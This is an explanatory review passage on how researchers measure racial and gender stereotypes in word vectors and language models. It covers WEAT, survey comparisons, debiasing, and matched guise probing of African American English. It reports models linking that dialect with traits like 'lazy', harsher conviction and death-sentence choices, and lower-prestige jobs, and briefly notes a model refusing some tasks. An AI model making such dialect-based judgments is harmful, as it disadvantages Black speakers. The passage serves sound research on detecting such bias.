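In all three tests, the European American names were closer to the pleasant words, relative to the unpleasant ones. The first IAT study had found an effect size of 1.17 in 26 people, but the web text's larger effect size of 1.41 doesn't show that it is more biased than they were. Caliskan and colleagues warn that the two figures aren't comparable, since the "subjects" of their test are words. The scales also differ, because WEAT divides by the spread of all the names together, which keeps its effect size from going above 2, whereas the usual effect size in psychology has no upper limit. A WEAT effect size of 1.41 means that about half of the variation in the names' scores lies between the two groups.

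Some of the African American names in the first IAT study were too rare in the web text to use, so Caliskan and colleagues dropped them and an equal number of randomly chosen European American names. This kept the lists the same length but did not make the remaining names equally common. Names also signal race indirectly, and may carry information about age or social class as well.

Other researchers have found the same advantage for European American names using different attribute words. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) took its words from the much longer emotion lists in LIWC, a dictionary for analysing text. It found no clear difference in emotional tone between male and female names, which suggests that the method doesn't automatically produce a gap between any two groups.

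Swinger and colleagues automated most of the researcher's choices. Their program sorted American first names into 12 clusters using only their vectors, then searched for the words most strongly tied to each cluster. The program was given no information about race, but the clusters still separated names partly by race, as well as by age and gender. In vectors from Google News, the words for one cluster included "aggravated robbery" and "felonious assault", and those for another included "illegal immigrant" and "deported". Because a search through thousands of words will always turn up some strong links by chance, the program repeated the search for comparison after 10,000 random rotations of the name vectors, which broke any real connection between names and words. Swinger and colleagues also showed the results to American crowd workers and asked about society's stereotypes, not the workers'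 own beliefs. The links were largely consistent with the stereotypes the workers reported.

The size of WEAT scores and what they measure are more doubtful. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that the test systematically overestimates bias, according to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), which advises treating WEAT results with caution. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects to comparing WEAT with the IAT because WEAT mixes explicit and implicit bias. Open insults and unconscious word choices both change the vectors, and the score cannot separate their effects. WEAT's racial tests also use pleasant and unpleasant words, like the usual race IAT, so they reveal little about particular traits such as laziness.

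### A century of ethnic stereotypes

In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) used word vectors to track stereotypes over time. They used a separate set of vectors for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, which other researchers had produced from American and other English-language books and texts. For the present, they used vectors from Google News. They represented each ethnic group by the average vector of 20 surnames common in it. Their score for a word is its distance from one group's average minus its distance from the other's, which in practice gives nearly the same results as cosine similarity.

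The study covers white, Asian and Hispanic people but not Black Americans, because Black and white Americans share so many surnames that the procedure produced almost identical lists for the two groups. Its ethnic results are therefore not evidence about stereotypes of African Americans.

To check the method, Garg and colleagues compared the vectors with census figures on who does which job. In the Google News vectors, an occupation's gender score accounted for about 50% of the variation in how many women worked in it. The figure was 28% for Hispanic workers and 6.5% for Asian workers. The occupations closest to Asian surnames included "professor", "physicist" and "scientist", and those closest to Hispanic surnames included "housekeeper" and "janitor". Some results were accidents of spelling, such as the occupation "smith", which ranked closest to white surnames because Smith is also a white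 surname.

An earlier version of the paper, by Garg and colleagues (2017), lists the adjectives most closely tied to Asian surnames, compared with white ones. In the 1910s they included "barbaric", "monstrous", "hateful" and "cruel". By the 1990s they included "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive". Over the century, Asian surnames became steadily less associated with words that writers used for outsiders. The overall pattern of adjectives changed most sharply in the 1960s, when a new law opened the way to more Asian immigration, and again in the 1980s. This timing is consistent with immigration changing how people wrote about Asian Americans, but it doesn't prove that it did. The lists are also noisy. "Dissolute" and "haughty" ranked near the top in the 1990s, though neither belongs to any familiar stereotype of Asian Americans. Garg and colleagues advise against reading much into the rank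 of a single word.

A text may associate a group with an occupation because many members of the group do that work, or because people believe they do. Garg and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a regression, a method that estimates how well each of several measures predicts a result when the others stay fixed. They predicted each occupation's score in the Google News vectors from the proportion of women who worked in it and from crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female it was. Alone, the ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the scores, and the proportion of women accounted for 41%. When the regression included both, the ratings still predicted the scores, but the proportion of women did not significantly improve the prediction.

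This is good evidence that word vectors follow stereotypes more closely than they follow employment figures. Employment may still influence the vectors indirectly, because people may get their stereotypes partly from seeing who does which job, and in the regression that influence would show up as an effect of the ratings. Garg and colleagues ran this regression only for gender, so it can't support a claim that racial associations in text go beyond real differences between groups.

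The people who published books in the 1910s were not a cross-section of the population, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that these books may not reflect the popular attitudes of the time. The match between the vectors and census figures on occupations is some reassurance that the vectors capture something real, but attitudes are harder to check than occupations.

### Comparing vectors with surveys

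Kozlowski and colleagues checked word vectors directly against people's opinions. In 2016 and 2017 they asked 398 Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, to rate 59 items on scales from 0 to 100. The items included foods, sports, music genres, occupations and first names. One scale ran from white to African American, and two others covered gender and social class. The researchers weighted the answers by race, education and sex so the sample better matched the American population.

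Kozlowski and colleagues placed the same items on a scale in the vectors by subtracting one word vector from another, which can isolate a difference in meaning. For example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen", so "woman" minus "man" works roughly as a step from male to female. They averaged several such differences to get a gender direction, and did the same with pairs such as "black" and "white" to get a racial direction. An item's score on each scale is its cosine similarity with the corresponding direction.

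They then correlated the scores with the average survey ratings for four sets of vectors:

| Text behind the vectors | Correlation for gender | Correlation for race |
|---|---|---|
| Google News | .88 | .70 |
| Wikipedia | .87 | .49 |
| Web pages | .90 | .42 |
| Books, 2000–2012 | .78 | .17 |

Gender scores matched the survey well whatever the text, but racial scores matched it fairly well with Google News and barely at all with the books. A researcher who used only one of these texts could therefore reach a very different conclusion about how well word vectors measure racial associations than one who used the other. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that the books contained too much technical and scholarly writing to reflect everyday racial associations. They had also converted the books to lower case, which left four pairs of words for the racial direction instead of six.

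Agreement also depended on how strongly people associated an item with race. For every pair of items in the same category that survey respondents had rated clearly differently, the researchers checked whether the Google News vectors put the two in the same order. The order matched for all pairs of first names, whose ratings differed greatly, but for only 51.8% of pairs of clothing items, whose ratings hardly differed. That is about what chance would produce.

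Word vectors can match survey responses even when both are inaccurate. Music historians trace techno partly to African American artists in Detroit in the 1980s, but it fell towards the white end of the scale in both the survey and the vectors. Most of the survey concerns the racial associations of things rather than the traits that people attach to racial groups, so vectors that match human associations for jazz may still not match human stereotypes about laziness.

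#### Why gender is easier to measure than race

Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, ran a broader test with words for people. They had 247 Americans on Mechanical Turk rate 57 identities, such as "doctor", "mother", "thug" and "senator", on 17 dimensions. These included Osgood's three dimensions (evaluation, potency and activity), age, gender, and seven ratings of how much an identity brought to mind an institution such as the family, medicine or politics.

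The remaining five concerned race and ethnicity, with respondents estimating what percentage of the people with each identity were white, Black, Hispanic or Latino, Asian and Middle Eastern. On average they guessed that 42.4% of thugs and 47.3% of criminals were Black, the two highest figures for any identity. These estimates count as racial stereotypes, although respondents were given an identity and asked about race, rather than given a racial group and asked about its traits, as in a trait survey.

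Joseph and Morgan then calculated each identity's position in 12 public sets of vectors. They tried several word lists for the ends of each dimension and several formulas, including those of Garg, Kozlowski and Swinger and their colleagues. They also included data from three earlier surveys. Across all these combinations, the average correlation between vectors and surveys was 0.32, which is well above zero but modest, accounting for only about 10% of the variation.

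The choice of vectors could lower the correlation by as much as 0.35, but no set was best overall. Nine of the 12 sets gave the highest correlation for at least one dimension. More sophisticated formulas barely helped. The word lists usually mattered little too, but when the researchers defined the gender dimension with the words from their survey scale instead of "he" and "she", the correlation fell by about 0.5.

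Accuracy depended most on the dimension being measured. The vectors did best on associations with institutions, and did well on gender but poorly on race. Joseph and Morgan were at first puzzled by the gap between gender and race, because people sort one another by race almost as automatically as by gender. The survey answers largely explain it, because the vectors were more accurate on dimensions where the average answers varied more from one identity to another (a correlation of 0.91). If respondents think that most identities contain roughly the same share of Black people, the averages lie close together, and small errors in either measure can change their order.

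The variation depends in turn on which identities the researchers pick. The list included "mother", "father", "sister" and "brother", which guarantee large differences in gender. It also included "black", "white", "Hispanic", "Asian" and "Arab", which would have varied most by race, but Joseph and Morgan left these out of the racial questions because people in a trial were confused when asked what percentage of white people are white. Joseph and Morgan accept that a list with more racialised identities and fewer gendered ones might reverse the result. Vectors captured race poorly for the identities tested, but the study doesn't establish how well they would do with others.

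In a second survey, another 402 people chose from four identities to answer questions about everyday life, such as who is most likely to be seen with a mother. The dimensions that best explained their choices tended to be the ones the vectors captured most accurately.

#### Extreme and widely shared beliefs

Joseph and Morgan also tested single beliefs, such as how old boys are. They took every identity that survey respondents clearly considered older or younger than boys and checked whether the vectors placed it on the same side. On average, the vectors matched the respondents in 74.9% of these comparisons. This figure somewhat overstates how well the method would work without survey data, because the researchers used only the best-performing combination of vectors, words and formula for each dimension, and they needed the survey data to identify it.

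Word vectors were almost perfectly accurate for beliefs at the far ends of a dimension and much less reliable near the middle. Respondents also agree most about beliefs at the ends, since an average can only reach the end of a scale if nearly everyone answers the same way. On the dimension for Black people, the vectors ranked "thug" and "criminal" perfectly but did poorly with "liberal". The factors Joseph and Morgan tested, including how common a word is and how many meanings it has, explained only about a third of the variation in accuracy.

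These results suggest caution in using word vectors to measure the stereotypes in the Princeton trilogy. So many students in 1933 believed that African Americans were lazy that the stereotype should show clearly in the writing of people like them. By the 2012 survey, few students chose "lazy". Word vectors are least reliable for such weak or disputed associations, so a low score for the word in recent text would be hard to interpret.

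Vectors may also be poor at separating one kind of stereotype from another. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, a review, describes a study in which Benedek Kurdi and colleagues looked for the mixed stereotypes that the stereotype content model predicts, such as warm but incompetent. They tested 20 social groups with vectors from 600 billion words of online text. Groups that scored high on warmth also tended to score high on competence, and IAT scores showed the same pattern. Implicit associations may be simpler than the opinions people give in surveys. Or both methods may mostly register whether a group goes with good words or bad ones, in which case neither could detect a mixed stereotype.

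### Why removing a bias direction leaves bias in place

If a direction in the vectors represents gender, it seems possible to delete it. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed this in 2016. Their method finds the direction g that best captures the difference between pairs such as "he" and "she", and then subtracts from the vector of each word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", the part that lies along it:

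w′ = w − (w · g) g

Here g has length 1. The new vector w′ is at right angles to g, so its cosine similarity with the gender direction is zero, and a test that uses only this direction will measure no bias.

Subtracting a word's position along the gender direction leaves its other numbers unchanged, so words can still be grouped by stereotype. For example, suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the first is the position along the gender direction. If "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8), "housekeeper" is (0.8, 0.6) and "engineer" is (−0.8, −0.6), the subtraction changes them to (0, 0.8), (0, 0.6) and (0, −0.6). Their gender scores are now all zero, but "nurse" and "housekeeper" still point the same way and "engineer" still points the opposite way. A program that uses the vectors could therefore continue to treat the stereotypically female jobs as one group. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg argued in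 2019 that this kind of debiasing covers up gender bias without removing it.

Joseph and Morgan found that the method's apparent success also depends on which words researchers test. In the vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had corrected, the correlation between the gender direction and people's beliefs about gender was 0.05 for the occupations in Bolukbasi's own data, but 0.4 for the identities in Joseph and Morgan's. Some of the remaining correlation may be harmless, because Joseph and Morgan's list includes words such as "mother" and "brother", whose gender the method deliberately keeps.

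Correcting one bias doesn't correct the others. Swinger and colleagues ran their search on the same corrected vectors and found many fewer significant associations for the most strongly male and female clusters of names, but offensive associations remained. Joseph and Morgan note that NumberBatch, the set of vectors with the least gender bias in an earlier comparison, was the only set whose scores consistently correlated strongly with people's beliefs about age. A developer who chose it to avoid sexism might therefore have introduced ageism.

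Race is harder to remove from word vectors than gender because it has no single direction. Kozlowski and colleagues note that the pairs "black" and "white", "Hispanic" and "white", and "Hispanic" and "black" each capture a different contrast, so subtracting the black-white direction would not remove all of the others. Swinger and colleagues show that deleting people's names from the vectors may not be enough either, because ordinary words can stand in for them.

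## Dialect as a cue: comparing model associations with trait surveys since 1933

A language model can process whole sentences, so researchers can give it something a person wrote and record which traits become more probable. They can't do this with a word vector, which summarizes how a whole body of text uses one word. Hofmann and colleagues gave language models text in African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE), in the most direct comparison of language models with historical data on racial stereotypes.

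### The matched guise technique

People asked directly about a dialect may hide their attitudes or not know them. Wallace Lambert and colleagues introduced the matched guise technique in 1960 to avoid this problem. Listeners hear the same message in two languages or dialects and judge each speaker's character. In the strictest version, unknown to the listeners, one person makes both recordings, so only the language or dialect changes.

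Sociolinguists have since applied the technique to AAE. Listeners identify its speakers as Black more often than chance, and attach racial stereotypes to them even when nobody has mentioned race. In one experiment, people heard a Black speaker give an alibi. They judged the speaker more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy when the alibi was in AAE.

Matched guise probing, the method behind Hofmann and colleagues' covert test, uses text instead of recordings. The researchers took 2,019 AAE tweets from a dataset that pairs each one with an SAE translation. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pairs and describes their origin. The dataset's makers kept only tweets that an earlier analysis had classed as AAE with 99.9% confidence, and paid Mechanical Turk workers to translate them.

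The preprint of the same study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), includes some of the pairs, and the translations aren't perfect. One turns "finna go to sleep" into "finally going to sleep", but "finna" means "about to". Another replaces the n-word, which the tweet uses as an ordinary word for a man, with "guy", so a model could be reacting to that word rather than to the dialect's grammar.

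The researchers also used 2,000 AAE tweets and 2,000 SAE tweets that were not translations of each other. This comparison is less controlled because the two groups of tweets may differ in topic, but it is more realistic because two job applicants would rarely post the same thought.

Small changes in a prompt can alter a model's probabilities, so each tweet went into nine prompts, such as "People who say … are". The overt test used similar prompts with "black" or "white" instead of a tweet.

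The study covered 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first three date from 2019, and the newest, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, is several generations behind the models in use today. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were trained on human feedback.

### From probabilities to a ranking of traits

The method works only for adjectives that are a single token in every model's vocabulary, and 37 of the 84 adjectives from the Princeton surveys qualified. This excluded "superstitious", the students' most common choice in 1933, so the 1933 top five for this comparison are, in order, "lazy", "ignorant", "musical", "religious" and "stupid". The shorter list also replaces "loyal to family ties" with the broader "loyal".

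For the paired tweets, the association score of an adjective x is

q(x) = (1/n) Σ log [P(x | AAE tweet i) / P(x | SAE tweet i)]

where n is the number of pairs. For the unpaired tweets, it is

q(x) = log [Σ P(x | AAE tweet i) / Σ P(x | SAE tweet i)]

With either formula, a positive score means the model links the adjective more with AAE. Suppose "lazy" has a probability of .004 after one AAE tweet and .002 after its translation, but .001 after a second AAE tweet and .002 after its translation. The two ratios are 2 and ½, so their logarithms cancel and the first formula gives zero. The second formula compares the totals, .005 and .004, so tweets with higher probabilities count for more, and the result is log 1.25, or about 0.22. Neither formula penalises rare adjectives, since a word's general frequency affects the top and bottom of each ratio equally.

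The researchers averaged the scores over prompts, model versions and both sets of tweets, and then ranked the adjectives. These were the top five for each model:

| | Overt: race named | Covert: dialect only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| RoBERTa | passionate, musical, radical, loud, artistic | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
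| T5 | radical, passionate, musical, artistic, ambitious | dirty, ignorant, rude, stupid, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

The covert lists are very similar, although different organisations built the models. The overt lists vary much more. GPT-2's is mostly unfavourable, while RoBERTa's and T5's are mostly favourable, even though neither model was trained on human feedback. Something other than human feedback must have contributed to the gap between overt and covert associations, perhaps the filtering of offensive pages from the training text.

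GPT-3.5's average combines scores from paired tweets, which had matching meanings, and unpaired tweets, which didn't. These two sets of scores correlated at only .19, compared with .70 or higher for the other models with full rankings, so the average obscures a difference between them. For example, GPT-3.5 linked adjectives such as "musical" and "artistic" with AAE in the paired tweets but not in the unpaired ones.

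### Measuring agreement with the surveys

To compare a model's ranking of adjectives with the list from a human survey, Hofmann and colleagues adapted average precision, a measure from search engine research. They went down the model's ranking from the top and, at each adjective that was also on the human list, calculated the share of adjectives so far that were on that list. They then averaged these shares.

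Average precision ignores the order of the human list. The researchers therefore calculated it five times, for the students' top adjective alone, then their top two, and so on up to five, and averaged the results:

agreement = (1/5) Σ AP(top i human adjectives, model's ranking), for i = 1 to 5

Suppose a model ranks the 1933 adjectives "lazy" 5th, "ignorant" 4th, "musical" 20th, "religious" 30th and "stupid" 2nd.

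| Human adjectives included | Their ranks in the model | Share at each rank | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| lazy | 5 | 1/5 | 0.200 |
| lazy, ignorant | 4, 5 | 1/4, 2/5 | 0.325 |
| lazy, ignorant, musical | 4, 5, 20 | 1/4, 2/5, 3/20 | 0.267 |
| lazy, ignorant, musical, religious | 4, 5, 20, 30 | 1/4, 2/5, 3/20, 4/30 | 0.233 |
| all five | 2, 4, 5, 20, 30 | 1/2, 2/4, 3/5, 4/20, 5/30 | 0.393 |

The agreement score is the mean of the last column, about 0.28. A perfect match scores 1, and randomly shuffled adjectives score 0.162 on average. A model's top five adjectives can therefore include three of the students' top five and still score much closer to chance than to a perfect match.

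The preprint gives the scores for each model and survey:

| | 1933 | 1951 | 1969 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, covert | 0.324 | 0.300 | 0.251 | 0.218 |
| RoBERTa, covert | 0.329 | 0.268 | 0.199 | 0.186 |
| T5, covert | 0.376 | 0.298 | 0.244 | 0.191 |
| GPT-3.5, covert | 0.466 | 0.297 | 0.272 | 0.230 |
| GPT-2, overt | 0.193 | 0.209 | 0.213 | 0.190 |
| RoBERTa, overt | 0.131 | 0.237 | 0.256 | 0.409 |
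| T5, overt | 0.135 | 0.204 | 0.211 | 0.160 |
| GPT-3.5, overt | 0.118 | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.233 |

The comparison leaves out GPT-4, the most advanced model in the study, because OpenAI's interface showed only the five most probable tokens, which is too few for a full ranking. The study therefore doesn't show which survey GPT-4's associations most resemble.

In all four models, covert associations agree less with the later surveys than with the 1933 survey. Agreement with the 1933 survey was higher for the paired tweets (0.383) than for the unpaired ones (0.284), so topic doesn't explain the match. The overt trend is weaker. Only RoBERTa's overt associations agree with any survey significantly more than expected by chance, and those of GPT-2 and T5 agree slightly better with the 1969 survey than with the 2012 one. Without RoBERTa, there would be little evidence that overt associations match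 the most recent survey best.

The statistical tests overstate the certainty of the covert result. The scores for 1933 have p-values below .001, but the tests treat each model's nine prompts as independent measurements, when they are mostly rewordings of the same question. Relative to the spread of the shuffled scores, the 1933 scores are between 1.5 (GPT-2) and 2.9 (GPT-3.5) standard deviations above chance. The same decline in all four models is better evidence than any single p-value.

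#### What the match with 1933 means

After the reduction to 37 adjectives, the 1933 and 1951 surveys have the same top five in a different order, with "musical" moving from third place to first. In the worked example, that move alone would lower the model's agreement from 0.28 with the 1933 survey to 0.22 with the 1951 survey, even if the model's ranking stayed the same. The drop between the first two surveys is therefore weak evidence that models reflect the stereotypes of one period rather than the other.

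The later decline occurs because the surveys became more favourable over time, while the models' covert associations are very unfavourable and so match the least favourable survey best. Hofmann and colleagues checked this with a favourability score like the one used for the surveys, except that it always covers the top five adjectives and, for models, weights them by association score instead of number of students. Covert associations were less favourable than the 1933 survey in every model. Overt associations were more favourable than the 2012 survey in every model except GPT-2.

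Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the covert stereotypes are more negative than any that researchers have recorded in people. This conclusion goes slightly beyond what the measures support. The models' score compares two dialects, whereas the students described African Americans without comparing them with anyone. If a model associates "musical" equally with writers of both dialects, the word won't appear on the model's list, though it would stay on a student's.

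A model that linked AAE with unfavourable adjectives in general could also match the 1933 survey. Across the four models with full rankings, the less favourable an adjective was, the more strongly the models tended to link it with the dialect (a rank correlation of −.64). The students in the 2012 survey showed no such tendency. But favourability does not fully explain the models' associations. "Cruel" has a lower favourability rating than "ignorant", yet it is not among the top covert adjectives of any model version. The covert lists concentrate on intelligence, laziness, dirtiness and manners, and some of this content was already in the 1933 survey.

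### Jobs, verdicts and sentences

Hofmann and colleagues next replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The average association score was −0.046, so a typical occupation was 4 to 5% less probable after AAE than after SAE. The models linked psychologists, professors and economists most with SAE. The occupations they linked most with AAE included cooks, soldiers, guards, singers and comedians.

The researchers then compared these scores with prestige ratings from the General Social Survey, which range from 1 to 9. Occupations more strongly associated with AAE tended to have lower prestige. The slope was −7.8, so an occupation one standard deviation closer to AAE was rated about 0.4 points lower. The association score accounted for 19% of the variation in prestige.

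The article says this trend holds for every model, although less clearly for GPT-3.5. In the preprint's figures, GPT-3.5's slope was only −0.9 and was not statistically significant (p = .3), partly because the model linked AAE so strongly with music and entertainment. There are again no results for GPT-4. The evidence about job prestige therefore comes from GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, not from the two models trained on human feedback.

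For the criminal cases, one set of prompts described a person accused of an unspecified crime, and the other described a person who had committed first-degree murder. The only evidence was a tweet unrelated to any crime. The researchers adjusted the probabilities of "acquitted" and "convicted", or "life" and "death", for how probable each word was without a tweet. They counted the word with the higher adjusted probability as the model's decision.

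| | Convicted, AAE | Convicted, SAE | Death sentence, AAE | Death sentence, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3% | 63.6% | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% | 60.9% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| T5 | not tested | not tested | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| All models | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |

Every difference is statistically significant except T5's. In a similar test of whether the writer's IQ was high or low, the answer was "low" for 67.0% of AAE texts and 60.3% of SAE texts.

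The gap between a model's death-sentence rates for AAE and SAE texts is more meaningful than the rates themselves, which depend on details of the model that have nothing to do with justice. Two sizes of GPT-2, for example, chose death for 5.5% and 57.2% of the AAE texts. The gap sometimes reversed in smaller models. The base versions of T5 and RoBERTa chose death more often for SAE texts than for AAE texts (16.5% against 11.1% for T5).

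The models also did not write out these verdicts as a user would see them. Hofmann and colleagues avoided this partly because some models would have needed "jail-breaking", prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The results show that dialect alone can change which outcome a model favours, but the experiment by design included none of the evidence in a real court file, so it can't show how much dialect would matter alongside that evidence.

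### Is the dialect really the cause?

To test whether the models were biased against dialects or non-standard text in general, the researchers measured stereotype strength. This is the average association score of the adjectives that the 1933 survey recorded as stereotypes of African Americans, minus the average score of the other adjectives. A stereotype strength of zero means that the model associates the dialect no more strongly with the stereotypical adjectives than with the others.

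They first compared AAE with Appalachian English, spoken in a mountainous region of the eastern United States, and Indian English. They used 226 short passages from stories, each in SAE and all three dialects. Stereotype strength was 0.029 for AAE, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English, though the Indian English score was not significantly different from zero. This ordering supports a specific link with AAE, but the evidence varied by model. In RoBERTa, Indian English scored 0.046, close to AAE's 0.053, and in T5 even the AAE score was not significant.

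Hofmann and colleagues next garbled the SAE tweets by randomly adding, deleting and replacing letters and words. The garbled tweets scored 0.048, about half the score of the AAE tweets (0.097), although they were much harder for the models to predict. Some of the effect of AAE may therefore come from unusual spelling in general. The researchers point out that random changes sometimes produce features of the dialect by chance, for instance by removing the "g" from "going". They also tested an invented error that AAE does not contain, "he am going", which produced no stereotyping.

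The best evidence comes from testing single features with short phrases, such as "she be drinking" and "she's usually drinking", that differ in one point of grammar and avoid the slang and slurs found in some of the tweets. All eight features tested strengthened the association with the stereotypical adjectives. The effect was largest for "be" used for habitual actions (0.111) and smallest for leaving the "s" off verbs, as in "she sing" (0.013). "Finna" scored 0.070, while "fixin to", a Southern expression with the same meaning, scored 0.033. Sentences with at least three AAE features produced stronger stereotyping than those with one.

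Together, these tests make it hard to explain the results by carelessness or informality alone. But most of them used only GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. GPT-3.5 was used only in the test of how many features a sentence contained, and GPT-4 was not used in any of them.

Hofmann and colleagues think the associations come from the training text, where writers sometimes imitate AAE to mock it. That is plausible, but they did not trace any association to particular documents.

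### Model size and human feedback

Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models predicted AAE text more accurately and had weaker overt stereotypes, but had stronger covert ones.

The figures for individual models are less uniform. Covert stereotype strength rose from 0.005 in the smallest version of T5 to 0.113 in the largest, and from 0.118 to 0.166 in RoBERTa. It barely changed in GPT-2 (0.087 to 0.089). GPT-3.5 had the highest score (0.187), but it also differed from the others in its training data and its use of human feedback, so size is only one possible reason for its score.

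Overt stereotype strength fell from 0.135 in GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, to −0.119 in GPT-3.5. Covert stereotype strength rose from 0.153 to 0.187, but this difference could be due to chance, so there is no clear evidence that human feedback made covert associations stronger.

The improvement in overt associations was probably larger than the published article suggests. The article gives GPT-3's average overt favourability as 0.22, but the preprint gives −0.22. The negative figure is almost certainly correct, because it fits the reported test statistic much better and GPT-3's top overt adjectives were "aggressive", "loud", "radical", "musical" and "lazy".

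### Changing only the post-training

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are commercial models that may differ in ways outsiders can't see. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, avoided this problem by starting with one base model, Llama 3 8B, and doing the post-training themselves, using DPO, ORPO and RLOO. DPO and ORPO train the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In RLOO, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and a separate reward model scores them. All three runs used Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers.

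The researchers then applied matched guise probing with all 84 Princeton adjectives, which they grouped by favourability. Positive scores mean a link with AAE and negative scores a link with SAE:

| Covert association score | Unfavourable traits | Neutral traits | Favourable traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (base model) | 0.353 | −0.025 | 0.230 |
| After DPO | 0.551 | −0.031 | 0.238 |
| After ORPO | 0.606 | 0.070 | 0.371 |
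| After RLOO | 0.426 | 0.003 | 0.281 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (Meta's own post-training) | 0.152 | −0.146 | −0.029 |

The base model associates both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with AAE, while neutral traits score close to zero. Older models mostly linked the dialect with unfavourable traits. All three post-training methods preserved the shape of the base model's pattern, but they strengthened the link with unfavourable traits and widened the gap between unfavourable and favourable ones. Barnhart and colleagues nevertheless conclude that post-training hardly changed the pattern. Meta's much longer post-training brought the scores for unfavourable traits closer to zero, but it also moved most traits towards SAE, which Barnhart and colleagues regard as a new bias.

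Training for longer or on other preference datasets made little difference. Using GPT-3.5 to translate about 75,000 of the training examples into AAE shifted scores towards AAE overall but did not remove the pattern. Mistral, another open model, started with a different pattern, which post-training also barely changed.

The overt results contradict those of Hofmann and colleagues. When the prompts named a racial group, the top five traits for African Americans were unfavourable on average in every model tested. One possible reason is that the longer list of adjectives includes many unflattering words missing from the 37-word list. The measurements are also unstable because they rest on only eight words for racial groups, such as "Black", "African" and "Caucasian", instead of thousands of tweets. Barnhart and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.2 that can process images, giving it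 SAE text along with photographs of Black and white people. It linked both the best and the worst traits with the white people, the opposite of the covert pattern. Whether a model's overt associations look favourable seems to depend heavily on how the prompt conveys race.

Barnhart and colleagues did not have the resources to retrain whole models, so they adjusted a small set of added parameters. Only DPO improved the model's answers according to both of the reward models used to rate them, and Llama 3 Instruct scored far higher than any version they trained. The experiment is good evidence that light post-training on general preferences leaves covert associations in place, but it can't show that a developer who set out to remove them would fail.

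### Tests on newer models

Kondapally and colleagues tested three more recent post-trained models (Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4) on the 2,019 tweet pairs. They asked each model to rate the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, grouped in opposite pairs such as intelligence/stupidity and determination/laziness. The models rated the AAE tweets lower on intelligence, politeness and articulation, and higher on aggression.

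The bias grew when the prompt named a tweet's dialect. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the earlier finding that overt associations are more favourable than covert ones, but the two results are compatible because the tests differ. Hofmann and colleagues named a race and supplied no writing, while Kondapally and colleagues gave the model both the tweet and the name of its dialect. The label may simply make the dialect easier for a model to recognise.

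A smaller replication, *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, asked three models to describe the writer of each text with three adjectives from a list of six. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose "lazy" for 10 of the 15 AAE texts and 3 of the 15 SAE texts, and "intelligent" for 7 AAE texts and 14 SAE texts. Phi-4 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, chose "lazy" for 8 AAE texts and 3 SAE texts, but "intelligent" for nearly all writers in both groups. When Claude had to choose between software engineer and janitor, it chose janitor for 14 of the AAE writers and 8 of the SAE writers. The other two models' job choices differed little between the groups.

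The replication also tested whether better prompts could narrow the gap between dialects. Asking for step-by-step reasoning about possible bias narrowed it for Claude, which began to refuse some tasks, but widened it for Llama 3.2. Having the model criticise and revise its own answer narrowed the gap for Claude and Llama, and almost closed it for Phi-4 Mini, where it was already small. The bias was scored by another language model, which may itself be biased.

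Results from newer models therefore support the basic finding that language models link AAE with unfavourable traits. A larger audit, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, found that 16 of 19 models rated AAE writers as less intelligent. These newer results don't show which decade's stereotypes the associations resemble, because a test with six or 12 traits cannot reproduce the ranking on which the comparison with 1933 was based.

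## Word-pairing tests modelled on the Implicit Association Test

Hofmann and colleagues could not rank traits for GPT-4 because most of the probabilities were not available through its interface. Word-pairing tests avoid this problem by using only the model's written answers. They adapt the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which times people as they sort words. A model's speed depends mostly on the length of its answer and the computers running it, so it is a poor measure of the model's associations. Researchers instead measure things such as which words a model pairs or how much reasoning it writes before answering.

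### Pairing words with groups

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns the IAT into a written task. It is the published version of the study in which GPT-4 matched all eight unpleasant words with "black". The prompt lists words in random order and asks the model to write one of two labels after each. The labels can be "black" and "white", or two names, and "neither" is not offered as an option.

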